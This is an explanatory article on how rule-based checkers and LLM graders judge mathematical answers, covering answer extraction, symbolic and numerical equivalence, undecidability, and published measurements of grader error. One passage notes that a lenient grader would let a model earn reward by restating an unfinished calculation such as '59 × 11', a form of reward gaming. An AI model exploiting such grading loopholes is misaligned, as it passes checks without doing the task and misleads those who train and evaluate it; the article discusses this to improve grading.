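# How LLM graders misjudge technical answers: equivalent expressions, notation, and absolute versus relative error

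## How technical answers are graded automatically

Automatic grading uses software to decide whether an answer to a question in mathematics, science or engineering agrees with an answer stored as correct. University homework systems already worked this way in the 2000s. Developers of large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in response to a prompt, now also depend on it because testing or training a model produces far more answers than people could read.

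There are two kinds of automatic grader. A rule-based checker is a program that compares an answer with a stored reference answer by string matching, computer algebra or a numerical test. An LLM grader is a language model that compares the two answers and returns a verdict. Many papers call it a judge or a model-based verifier.

### From question to verdict

Each item has a question and a reference answer, which is the answer stored as correct. The model under test writes a response, sometimes several pages long, that contains the candidate answer, which is the one to be graded. The grader finds the candidate answer (extraction), compares it with the reference answer (comparison) and returns a verdict, usually just "correct" or "incorrect".

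Suppose a question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and the reference answer is 1/2. The response ends with "Both outcomes are equally likely, so the probability is `\boxed{0.5}`." The `\boxed{}` command belongs to LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics, and many models have learned to put their final answers inside it. The grader extracts 0.5 and then compares it with 1/2 to determine whether the two match.

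Extraction can fail because most checkers use a fixed pattern, such as "take whatever follows the word Answer" or "take the contents of the last box", and models do not keep to one format. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) gives examples from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where a single model sometimes boxed its answer and sometimes wrote out the text of an option ("fornix") instead of its letter. When the pattern finds nothing, the checker usually marks the response incorrect, however good it was. One way round this is to use a language model only for extraction. *Automated Evaluation of LLMs for Math Benchmark* adopts this design, using an LLM to pick out the answer and fixed rules to standardise and compare it.

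Checkers that use computer algebra must also parse the extracted text, turning it into a mathematical object. Parsing can fail without warning. One older checker kept only the 0 from the equation of a plane, 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0.

### One pair of answers, four comparisons

String matching compares an answer with the reference character by character, so it marks `0.5` incorrect if the reference is `1/2`. Developers reduce such errors with normalisation, which applies rewriting rules to both strings before comparing them, such as deleting spaces, dropping dollar signs, and turning `\dfrac` into `\frac`. Some routines include a rule that rewrites the exact string `0.5` as `\frac{1}{2}`, but this doesn't help with `0.25` and `1/4`. String matching is fast and predictable, but it doesn't account for what the characters mean.

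When a computer algebra system checks an answer, the grade depends on which test the programmer calls. STACK, an online assessment system for university mathematics, offers several. The strictest one determines whether two expressions have the same parse tree, meaning the same numbers and operations in the same arrangement. STACK's *CasEqual* shows that 0.5 against 1/2 gets a mark of 0 on this test, with a note that the two are algebraically equivalent. The more common test, described in STACK's *Equivalence answer tests*, subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies, and returns "true" if the result is zero, so it accepts 0.5 for 1/2.

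The same split exists in SymPy, the Python computer algebra library that many graders use. Its `==` operator treated the fraction 1/2 and the decimal 0.5 as equal until version 1.13. In the discussion under Benjamin's *SymPy 1.13.0rc1 released* (2024), SymPy developer Aaron Meurer explained that `==` tests whether two expressions have the same structure, not whether they are mathematically equal. A routine software update could therefore have changed the verdict on our example for a grader that relied on `==` alone.

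Subtracting and simplifying is a strong test, but it has limits. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can decide whether two symbolic expressions are equal in every case. STACK's developers give an example from Cardano's *Ars Magna*, where their test cannot establish that the cube root of (√108 + 10) minus the cube root of (√108 − 10) is exactly 2. They also advise against algebraic tests for decimals, because the test can fail to match 452 with 4.52 × 10². Computer algebra also needs input it can parse, so it cannot process "one half" written in words.

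A numerical test evaluates both answers and accepts the candidate if it differs from the reference answer by no more than a set tolerance. 0.5 passes for 1/2 because the difference is zero, and Cardano's expression also matches its reference answer, apart from rounding. For formulas with variables, some homework systems substitute random numbers and compare the results, which works well for most school and first-year calculus. However, a numerical test cannot distinguish an exact answer from a close one. Some public grading code accepts a deviation of one part in a thousand. At that setting, 0.5004 passes for 1/2, and 2,001 passes for 2,000 even if the question asked for the number of possible arrangements, where 2,001 is wrong.

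An LLM grader instead reads both answers as text. *math500*, from Stanford's Hazy Research group, uses this method for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The code prompts a language model to judge whether two solutions are equivalent. The prompt tells the model to focus on the final answer and on mathematical equivalence, and gives 1/2 = 0.5 as an example of equivalent answers. The model returns a short explanation and a value of true or false. It extracts and compares the answers in one step, without a parser, so an answer such as "one half" or "a 50 percent chance" needs no rule of its own. If three attempts produce no readable verdict, the program falls back to extracting both answers and comparing normalised strings.

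However, this code does not pass the question to the language model, even though it has the question available. If the question had said "give your answer as a fraction in lowest terms", 0.5 might deserve a different verdict, but the grader would not have that instruction. An LLM grader also returns a judgement without any calculation that guarantees it, which matters much more for two long trigonometric expressions than for 1/2 and 0.5.

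Checkers often combine several comparisons. Math-Verify is an open-source rule-based checker from Hugging Face. According to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it first compares normalised strings and checks structural equality with SymPy, and for numeric expressions it also compares their values within a set precision and runs a test that simplifies their difference. If passing any one test is enough, each added test gives both correct and wrong answers another way to pass.

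### Grading errors and where they end up

A grader can mark a correct answer wrong (a false negative) or a wrong answer correct (a false positive), and one defect can cause both. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined five rule-based checkers and found that one could lose the exponent when it parsed a boxed a². Such a checker may reject a² when the reference answer is a², and accept it when the reference answer is a.

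Verdicts have two main uses. The first is to calculate a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models, and the score is the percentage of responses graded correct, often averaged over several responses to each question. False negatives lower the score and false positives raise it, so they can offset each other and leave the score looking about right even when many verdicts are wrong.

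The other destination is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces many responses and the training procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. He and colleagues had a rule-based checker assign each response a reward of 1 or 0. For every question the model wrote a group of responses, and the procedure scored each response relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

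A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose four responses to the coin question are all correct, three ending in 1/2 and one in 0.5. With correct grading, all four rewards are 1, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. If the checker rejects the decimal, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each response ending in 1/2 then has an advantage of about +0.58, and the one ending in 0.5 has an advantage of about −1.73. The training signal from that question comes entirely from the grading error, and it makes the model less likely to give the correct answer as a decimal.

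How an answer is graded can depend on which packages are installed. A reward function in the reinforcement learning library of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, compares answers with Math-Verify if that package is installed and compares plain strings if it is not.

He and colleagues dropped two of the five checkers early, the one that lost exponents and another that sometimes stalled. Of the remaining three, they adopted Math-Verify, which produced fewer false positives and false negatives than the other two, although they published no error rates. They also found that parsing the reference answer directly could alter the expression, so they wrapped it in `\boxed{}` first.

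### How much rule-based checking missed

Two sets of measurements give an idea of the scale. Both concern rule-based checkers only.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, now inactive, was Hugging Face's public ranking of language models. One of its tests used 1,324 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The checker expected each response to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." and passed the answer to SymPy. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (February 2025) reports that when Hugging Face replaced this checker and re-evaluated all 3,751 models, each was credited with an average of 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points, probably because many algebra answers are sets or matrices, which the old checker handled badly.

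The errors affected some models more than others. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because they usually box their answers, which the old checker could not read. Some models rose 200 places or more in the ranking, which was meant to compare mathematical ability but had partly measured how models formatted their answers.

Hugging Face sorted the failures by stage. At the extraction stage, the old checker missed answers such as a correct 7/9 at the end of an ordinary sentence. At the parsing stage, it failed on expressions including intervals, matrices and "100%". At the comparison stage, it rejected answers it had already parsed, such as 0.333333 for 1/3. Hugging Face did not report how many points were lost at each stage or how many of the newly accepted answers were correct, so the gain of 61 problems marked correct is only an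 approximate count of the false negatives fixed.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (May 2026) comes closer to separating the stages. It applied three rule-based checkers to the same responses from two Qwen3 models, with eight responses to each problem. Checker A looked for a line beginning "Answer:", as the prompt had requested, and compared normalised strings. Checker B did the same, but looked inside `\boxed{}` if it found no such line. Checker C was Math-Verify, which used its own extraction method and compared answers with SymPy. AIME, in the lower rows, is an American competition whose answers are all whole numbers.

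| Model and test | A: "Answer:" line, strings | B: box as fallback, strings | C: Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |

The choice of checker changed the 8B model's score on MATH-500 by 77.8 points. Extracting the answer from the box added 59.6 points. Replacing string comparison with Math-Verify added the other 18.2, and the answers it newly marked correct included 0.5 for 1/2, 2√2 for √8 and x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)².

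Most of the 18 points probably reflect equivalence, but a few may well come from extraction or parsing, since checker C changed the extraction method along with the comparison. As a rough check, the same change of checker added 2.5 and 3.3 points in the AIME rows, where the answers are whole numbers and leave little room for equivalent forms.

The extraction figure depends even more on its setting. It comes from Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out long reasoning before the solution and tended to box the answer whatever the prompt asked for. Sang, Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models without that mode in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*. The "Answer:" pattern missed a correct boxed answer in 18.1% of responses from the smallest model and 2.7% from the largest. Those rates are still enough to reorder a ranking, but they are far below 60 points.

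Grading can also distort a comparison of one model before and after training. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* includes results for the 8B model after it was trained to write shorter responses. Its MATH-500 score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under checker A but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under checker C. The trained model had started putting its answer on a plain "Answer:" line, which suited checker A, but Math-Verify's default extraction missed such lines when the answer was a word or a letter. A second extraction pass for those lines restored 3.23 points, nearly all of the apparent loss.

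In both studies a better rule-based checker recovered the missing points, so neither shows by itself that grading needs a language model. The argument for LLM graders starts from the errors that the better checker still makes. He and colleagues warn that Math-Verify can fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, argue that symbolic comparison does not generalize to the many forms in which models write answers. They present failures from two popular evaluation frameworks and propose an LLM grader instead. However, LLM graders also make mistakes and need upkeep. *CompassVerifier*, which introduces a small language model built specifically for grading, points out that general-purpose LLMs need their prompts adapted repeatedly, much as pattern matching needs new rules.

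## What makes two answers equivalent

To judge whether a grader has made a mistake, we need to know which answers should count as equivalent, and that depends on the question as well as the expressions. For example, x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1) are equivalent answers to a question that asks for an area in terms of x, but only the second correctly answers "factor x² − 1".

A question fixes the kind of object it asks for, such as a number, a function, a set or a family of solutions. It also fixes a domain, the values of the variables for which the answer must hold. It may allow correct answers to differ in an added constant, a sign, a scale factor or the order of elements, and it may require a form, such as a fraction in lowest terms. Two answers are equivalent for a question if they describe the same object of the right kind everywhere on the domain, apart from the differences allowed, and both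 have any required form.

Most questions don't fully state which answers count as equivalent and rely on convention. *AI-assisted Automated Short Answer Grading of Handwritten University Level Mathematics Exams* (Liu, Chatain et al., 2024) gives the roots of a polynomial as an example. A student can write x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2i, x₃ = −2i, or the set {1, 2i, −2i}, or use ±2i, or put √−4 in place of 2i. The roots form a set, so their labels and order don't matter, and all four versions are equivalent. Order does matter for the coordinates of a point, so (1, 2) and (2, 1) are different answers.

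Some developers put the convention into the grader's prompt. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) uses an LLM grader to recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. By default, the grader is to judge answers "up to the standard equivalence relation for that object". This covers reordering and scale factors without listing them, provided the LLM correctly identifies the standard relation.

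Prompts that list the permitted differences can contradict each other. The prompt in *AgentMath* (2025) allows variables to be renamed, so f(x) = x² matches g(y) = y². The prompt in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) does not accept y² + 2y + 1 as a match for x² + 2x + 1. Each rule suits some questions. If a question asks for a function, the name of its argument is arbitrary, but if it defines x as the side of a square and asks for the area, an answer in y uses an undefined variable. STACK lets the question writer choose between its usual algebraic test and one that looks for a substitution of variables that would make the two expressions equivalent.

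### Four worked cases

The questions in these cases are made-up illustrations.

"Find an antiderivative of sin x cos x." One response is sin²x/2 and another is −cos(2x)/4. Since cos 2x = 1 − 2 sin²x,

−cos(2x)/4 = sin²x/2 − 1/4

The two antiderivatives of sin x cos x differ by 1/4 at every x, and both are correct because the derivative of a constant is zero. A checker that subtracts one from the other and requires a difference of zero will reject a correct answer. It should instead differentiate the candidate answer and compare the result with sin x cos x. If the question adds the condition F(0) = 0, only sin²x/2 is correct.

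The answer x is a correct simplification of √(x²) if x is a length, but not if x can be any real number, because at x = −3 the root is 3. Replacing √(x²) with x means rewriting (aᵇ)ᶜ as aᵇᶜ. According to STACK's documentation, Maxima, the computer algebra system it uses, does not normally make this step because it is not always correct. A question author who knows the step is safe for a particular question can force it. Some prompts for LLM graders also cover domains. The grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), for the MathArena evaluation platform, allows expanded and factored forms but requires the grader to preserve domains, conditions and signs.

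Suppose a question asks for the expansion of (x + 1)(x + 2), and the reference answer is x² + 3x + 2. A response that repeats (x + 1)(x + 2) equals the reference answer for every x, but it has not done what the question asked. A test of algebraic equivalence accepts this response. A test for identical structure rejects it, but also rejects 2 + 3x + x², which is a correct expansion. The right test is stricter than the first and looser than the second. STACK has one that ignores only differences in the order and grouping of terms, plus any covered by a few optional rules.

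Suppose a question asks for an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) for the eigenvalue 3. An eigenvector is a nonzero vector that the matrix multiplies by a number, here 3. The matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), so (1, 1) is correct, and so is every nonzero multiple of it, such as (2, 2) or (−5, −5). A grader that compares components with the reference answer (1, 1) would reject these multiples. If the question asks for an eigenvector of length 1, correct answers can differ only in sign.

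For both the antiderivative and the eigenvector, the safest test is whether the candidate answer has the property the question asked for, which requires little use of the reference answer.

### Why no procedure settles every case

Even when the question leaves nothing open, the grader may still have to decide whether two expressions define the same function. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always do this. His theorem, as Weisstein, in *Richardson's Theorem*, states it, concerns the class of expressions built from:

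- the rational numbers, π and ln 2
- the variable x
- addition, multiplication and composition (putting one expression inside another)
- the sine, exponential and absolute value functions

Whether an expression E in this class equals zero is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every E. Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero, so equality is also undecidable. The theorem applies to every computer program, including an LLM grader.

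*Undecidable problems* (2012) sketches a proof for expressions in several variables. It starts from polynomial equations p = 0 with integer coefficients. No algorithm can determine for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Now sin πx is zero exactly when x is a whole number, so sine can carry a question about whole numbers over to the real numbers. Define

L = −2 + 4p² + G · (sin²πx₁ + … + sin²πxₙ)

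where G is a polynomial whose values are positive and grow very quickly. If p = 0 has a whole-number solution, the last two terms vanish there and L equals −2. If it has none, a suitable G keeps L above 1 everywhere. An algorithm that could always determine whether L ever goes negative would therefore settle the equation, which is impossible. The absolute value then turns this into a question of equality, because |L| and L are the same function exactly when L never goes negative. The paper mentions automatic homework graders as programs that face this problem.

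Ordinary grading is still feasible despite the theorem. For polynomials, a program can multiply everything out and compare coefficients. Numbers are also easier to compare than functions. According to *Calcium* (2020), which describes software for exact arithmetic, Richardson later constructed a procedure for comparing elementary numbers, which include those built with exponentials and logarithms. The procedure always succeeds if Schanuel's conjecture is true, and runs forever on any counterexample. This conjecture from number theory rules out accidental identities between exponentials. *What is a closed-form number?* says the procedure more or less solves the problem in practice, although *Calcium* says that apparently nobody had implemented it fully.

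*Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965--1975* (2025) points out that working software relies partly on heuristics. These can fail on simple answers. STACK treats the sets {−√2/√3} and {−2/√6} as different, although the numbers are equal, unless the question's author adds a simplification command. Its developers do not apply that command everywhere because it would expand expressions that should stay as they are.

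A program that checks equivalence also needs a way to return no verdict. Wolfram's documentation for the equality test in its computer algebra language includes the pair ln(√2 + √3) and ln(5 + 2√6)/2. They are equal, since (√2 + √3)² = 5 + 2√6, but the test cannot establish this and returns the equation unchanged. If the surrounding code counts anything other than "true" as incorrect, it will reject a correct answer.

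### Testing at random points

A program can test whether two expressions are equal without symbolic manipulation by substituting the same random numbers for the variables in both. The expressions are not equal if the resulting values differ, while matching values are evidence that they are equal. For polynomials, there is an upper bound on the probability that unequal expressions produce matching values.

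*Simple generators of rational function fields* (2026) gives the bound, usually known as the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Let f be a nonzero polynomial of degree d, and choose each variable's value independently and uniformly from a finite set S. Then

probability that f = 0 at the chosen point ≤ d / |S|

where |S| is the number of elements in S. To compare two polynomials, take f to be their difference. If f has degree 10 and S contains a million values, a single test misses the difference at most once in 100,000 tries. Two independent tests both miss it at most once in ten billion. With exact arithmetic, equal polynomials always pass, so the only possible error is a false positive.

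The choice of S matters. The expressions x³ + 2x and 3x² differ by x(x − 1)(x − 2), so they agree at 0, 1 and 2, and a checker that tested only those values would mark them equal. At x = 3 their values are 33 and 27. If the checker picks one digit from 0 to 9, three of the ten choices give a false match, which is exactly the bound of 3/10.

The lemma doesn't cover roots, logarithms or sines. If the program samples only positive numbers, √(x²) and x agree at every point it tests. The function L from the proof above is a more extreme case. It falls below zero only very close to the whole-number solutions, so |L| and L would agree at almost any random real point even when they are different functions.

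Rounding can make a numerical check accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. The expressions (1 − cos x)/x² and 2 sin²(x/2)/x² are equal wherever x is not zero, but a check that compared them at x = 10⁻⁸ would reject a correct answer. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so the computer rounds cos x to 1 and gets 0 for the first expression and 0.5 for the second.

False positives come from numbers that nearly coincide. A famous example is

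e^(π√163) ≈ 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925

This number lies within about 10⁻¹² of an integer but is not one. Telling the two apart takes about 30 significant digits, so a double-precision test with any workable tolerance would accept the integer as an exact value. *Finite models for positive combinatorial and exponential algebra* (2024) mentions a cruder coincidence between π + 20 and e^π, which differ by less than 0.001 and would pass as equal under a tolerance of one part in a thousand.

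Adding digits helps with each of these pairs, but no fixed number of digits is enough for all of them. *Calcium* gives the example of exp(−e^(−e^N)), which is never exactly 1 but differs from 1 by only about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶⁵ at N = 5.

### A sum and its closed form

Competition problems can have equivalent answers that look nothing alike. One problem from a Chinese team selection test asks for the smallest possible value of min(a₁, 1) + min(a₂, 3) + … + min(aₙ, 2n − 1), where a₁, …, aₙ are the numbers 1 to n in some order. The reference answer is the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n. GPT-5 gave an equivalent answer, n(n + 1)/3 rounded up to a whole number.

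*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports that two LLM graders disagreed about this answer. GPT-5 mini accepted it, while Omni-Judge rejected it on the grounds that one expression contained a rounding function and the other a sum. The question did not require any particular form, so the correct verdict depends only on whether the two expressions are equal for every n, which is easy to check for small n.

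| n | Terms of the reference sum | Sum | n(n + 1)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 + 2 + 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 7 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 7 | 1 + 3 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 19 | 18.67 |
| 8 | 1 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 9 | 1 + 3 + 5 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 30 | 30 |

Rounding up the last column gives the sum every time. The rows also suggest the proof: the terms climb through the odd numbers and then count down to 1. The switch comes where 2i − 1 overtakes n + 1 − i, so the odd numbers last as long as i ≤ (n + 2)/3. Let m be the largest whole number that satisfies this. The first m odd numbers add up to m², and the remaining terms run from n − m down to 1, so

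sum = m² + (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2

The value of m depends on the remainder when n is divided by 3:

- If n = 3q, then m = q and the sum is 3q² + q, which is exactly n(n + 1)/3.
- If n = 3q + 1, then m = q + 1 and the sum is 3q² + 3q + 1. Here n(n + 1)/3 is 3q² + 3q + 2/3, which rounds up to the same number.
- If n = 3q + 2, then m = q + 1 and the sum is (q + 1)(3q + 2), which is again exactly n(n + 1)/3.

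So GPT-5's answer is equivalent to the reference answer, and Omni-Judge's verdict was a false negative. The table is itself a proof, because both sides are quadratic in q for each remainder, and two quadratics that agree at three points are identical. The table has three values of n for each remainder. If we didn't know that both sides were quadratic, the nine matching rows would only be strong evidence.

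### The instruction to allow only trivial simplifications

Many developers discourage LLM graders from doing nontrivial simplification. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) used GPT-4o as the grader and gave it two expressions without the question, the instruction "Only perform trivial simplifications", and some examples. The grader had to reply "Yes" or "No" with no explanation. The examples accept 1.5 for 3/2 and (x + 1)² for x² + 2x + 1. They reject 3245/5 for 649, with a note that the two are equal but the grader should not accept answers that need nontrivial simplification.

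The instruction has some advantages. A model given a calculation is usually supposed to finish it, and 3245/5 leaves a division undone. Without a rule like this, a model could answer "what is 59 × 11?" with "59 × 11" and get credit, which would be a serious loophole in reinforcement learning. The instruction also suits a grader that must reply in one word, because it has no room to work through long algebra and might otherwise guess that two complicated expressions match. In effect, the developer accepts more false negatives in the hope of fewer false positives.

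"Trivial" has no fixed meaning. Dividing 3245 by 5 is primary school arithmetic, while recognising (x + 1)² takes some algebra, yet the examples accept only the second. *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti, 2025) used nearly the same prompt with GPT-4.1, but allowed a "reasonable numerical tolerance" and changed the verdict on 3245/5 to "Yes", so the same correct answer would pass in one study and fail in the other.

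A grader that followed the instruction literally would reject the closed form of the min-sum, however certain the proof. It would also reject ln(5 + 2√6)/2 in place of ln(√2 + √3), and probably one of the two antiderivatives of sin x cos x. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly treats two expressions as different if converting one to the other takes several non-obvious steps. Such rules probably lead graders to reject correct answers most often on hard problems, where a correct answer is more likely to look very different from the reference answer.

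An example in the prompt from *Nemotron-Math* (2025) has flawed reasoning. The predicted answer is 71 and the expected answer is 12√35, and the explanation is that this is non-trivial to simplify, "so the answers are different". They are different, because 12√35 is about 70.993, but difficulty in simplifying doesn't show that. A grader that reasoned this way would reject any correct answer that was hard to check.

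The instruction doesn't reliably enforce form either. If the question is "expand (x + 1)²" and the response repeats (x + 1)², a GPT-4o grader that follows the examples in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* will accept it. A developer who wants to exclude 3245/5 would do better to require a single integer and let the grader accept any expression of the required form that it can show to be equal.

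*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) takes the opposite approach to algebra. Its prompt tells the grader to verify the algebra and gives n(n + 1)/2 and n²/2 + n/2 as an example of equivalent answers. The grader must also write out its analysis before giving a grade. Under this prompt, the closed form of the min-sum can pass, but only if the LLM gets the algebra right.

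## How often LLM graders misjudge equivalence

Published error rates for LLM graders vary widely. In one study, GPT-5 and a set of fixed rules disagreed on fewer than 1% of whole-number answers. In another, GPT-4o rejected more than 90% of the correct formulas in a collection of hard cases. Both results can be right, because the studies chose their cases differently, covered different kinds of answer and allowed the graders different amounts of reasoning.

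### Two graders on the same answers

Omni-Judge's wrong rejection of GPT-5's closed form for the min-sum is one example from a broader comparison of two LLM graders by Ballon and colleagues. They started from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for marking against an exact answer, mostly because they needed a missing image or asked for a proof or an estimate. The revised benchmark, Omni-MATH-2, has 4,181 problems without the tagged ones.

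Five models answered these problems, and both graders marked every answer. Omni-Judge is an inexpensive open model that Omni-MATH's creators trained for grading. GPT-5 mini is a general-purpose model that used a grading prompt from another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. Each grader saw the problem, the response and the reference answer.

| Model | Score with Omni-Judge | Score with GPT-5 mini | Difference |
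|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99% | 86.87% | +0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 83.47% | 84.53% | −1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43% | 89.93% | −6.50 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.45% | 82.95% | −5.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93% | 79.29% | −4.36 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked third when Omni-Judge was the grader and first when GPT-5 mini was. The 95% intervals extend little more than a point on either side of each score, so chance doesn't explain the differences for Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude.

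The gap between the two graders also varied by subject. In calculus, which had only 203 problems, Omni-Judge scored all five models lower than GPT-5 mini did, by between 3.0 points (Kimi) and 11.7 points (DeepSeek). In geometry the gaps were between 1.1 and 5.6 points. For three models the gap was much larger on harder problems. It grew from 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems to 12.0 on the hardest for Gemini, from 3.1 to 9.7 for DeepSeek, and from 2.5 to 6.7 for Claude. For GPT-5 and Kimi the gap changed direction, and on the hardest quarter Omni-Judge scored them 2.3 and 3.9 points higher than GPT-5 mini did.

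The graders disagreed on 338 (8%) of GPT-5's answers, but the two scores they gave it differ by only about one point. Omni-Judge must therefore have been stricter in about 191 of those cases and more lenient in about 147.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements. Fourteen were due to dataset errors, 11 with a wrong or incomplete reference answer and three with an ill-posed question. When dataset errors are excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, which the published counts suggest is 81 of 84. The mathematicians attributed 75 of its errors to misjudged equivalence and two to extraction.

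Some of these errors involved very little algebra. One problem asks for the height of a conical flask, given the depth of the water when the flask is upright and when it is upside down. The reference answer is 1/2 + √93/6, and GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6. These are equal because 1/2 is 3/6. Omni-Judge rejected the answer, citing a geometry mistake that GPT-5 had not made.

The 96.4% figure covers only answers on which the graders disagreed, so it is not Omni-Judge's error rate. If the 100 cases are typical of the 338, Omni-Judge gave a wrong verdict on at least about 7% of GPT-5's answers, and GPT-5 mini gave one on at least about 1%, mostly where the reference answer was faulty.

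### Errors that both graders share

An audit of disagreements between two graders misses the answers that both misjudge in the same way. In 28 of the problems that Ballon and colleagues had tagged, an image was missing and GPT-5 correctly replied that it did not have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies incorrect and Omni-Judge marked 27 incorrect, so an audit of disagreements would have found only one of these errors. The researchers found the other 27 by reading the responses.

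Estimation problems led to similar errors. In one, the task is to estimate how many integers up to a million are "almost-square", a property defined in the question, and points depend on how close the estimate is. GPT-5 answered 143,498, while the exact count is 130,348. The scoring formula gives this estimate 18.44 out of 25 points, but Omni-Judge marked it incorrect. Across the estimation problems, the two graders agreed on 88% of verdicts, and both often rejected strong estimates.

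Nobody has measured how many errors the graders share on the 4,181 exact-answer problems. Checking a random sample of all their verdicts, including those on which they agree, would show this.

### Where an LLM and a rule-based checker disagree

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, also studied disagreements, but between an LLM grader (OpenAI's o3) and a rule-based checker (Math-Verify). Both graded responses by two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, to questions whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The researchers then took 100 cases that only Math-Verify had accepted and 100 that only o3 had accepted.

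Two people labelled each case, and the researchers kept the 168 where the labels matched. This collection, Principia VerifyBench, has 75 equivalent pairs and 93 that are not equivalent.

o3 was right in 94.05% of the cases and Math-Verify in 5.95%. These figures have to add up to 100%, because the two graders gave opposite verdicts on every case and exactly one of them was right each time. They show that o3 is the one to trust when the two disagree, but not how often Math-Verify is wrong overall.

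The results also include precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the grader accepts). We can calculate from these that o3 wrongly rejected five answers and wrongly accepted five, while Math-Verify wrongly rejected 70 and wrongly accepted 88. The study's design split the two kinds of disagreement evenly, so we can't tell from these counts which kind of error is more common in ordinary use.

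The paper mentions 13 LLM graders but gives results for nine. Their agreement with the human labels ranged from 81.55% for a 3-billion-parameter grader to 95.24% for GPT-OSS-120B. The small general-purpose model Qwen3-4B reached 92.26%, only five cases behind the top score, so the ranking of the best graders means little. GPT-OSS-120B was also grading answers that it or a smaller model from the same family had written. Dropping the 32 cases without an agreed label probably removed some of the hardest ones.

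Aggarwal and colleagues also found grading errors that can be detected without a reference answer. While building a training set, they had GPT-OSS-120B compare eight answers to the same question in pairs. Sometimes it judged answer A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but not A to C, so at least one of the three verdicts had to be wrong. The researchers added a step that can reverse a verdict when comparisons with the other answers contradict it.

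They then tested how much the choice of grader matters in reinforcement learning. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 13.3% across their benchmarks. After training on questions with complex answers, it averaged 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader and 16.3% with Math-Verify. The average fell to 9.5% with general-verifier, a specialised 1.5-billion-parameter grader, even though it had agreed with the human labels in 82.74% of cases. After training on questions with mostly numerical answers, the model averaged between 28.7% and 30.5% with each of the three graders.

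### Answers that the rules reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimated how often rule-based checkers fail and how many of those failures LLM graders fix. They collected 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled each response as correct or incorrect, and its labels closely matched human judgments on a sample of 1,000.

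On responses from a strong reasoning model, three rule-based checkers had precision above 99%, so almost every answer they accepted was correct. Their recall averaged 86% and was 78% on the hardest training set. Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve more of the complex questions whose answers the rules handle badly. The 88 false positives in Principia VerifyBench don't contradict the high precision, because that sample deliberately included 100 answers that Math-Verify had accepted and o3 had rejected.

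Huang and colleagues then gave the LLM graders only those answers that one of the rule-based checkers, Math-Verify, had not accepted.

| LLM grader | Trained for grading? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 84% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 79% | 59% |
| xVerify-3B | Yes | 90% | 78% |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | Yes | 90% | 86% |

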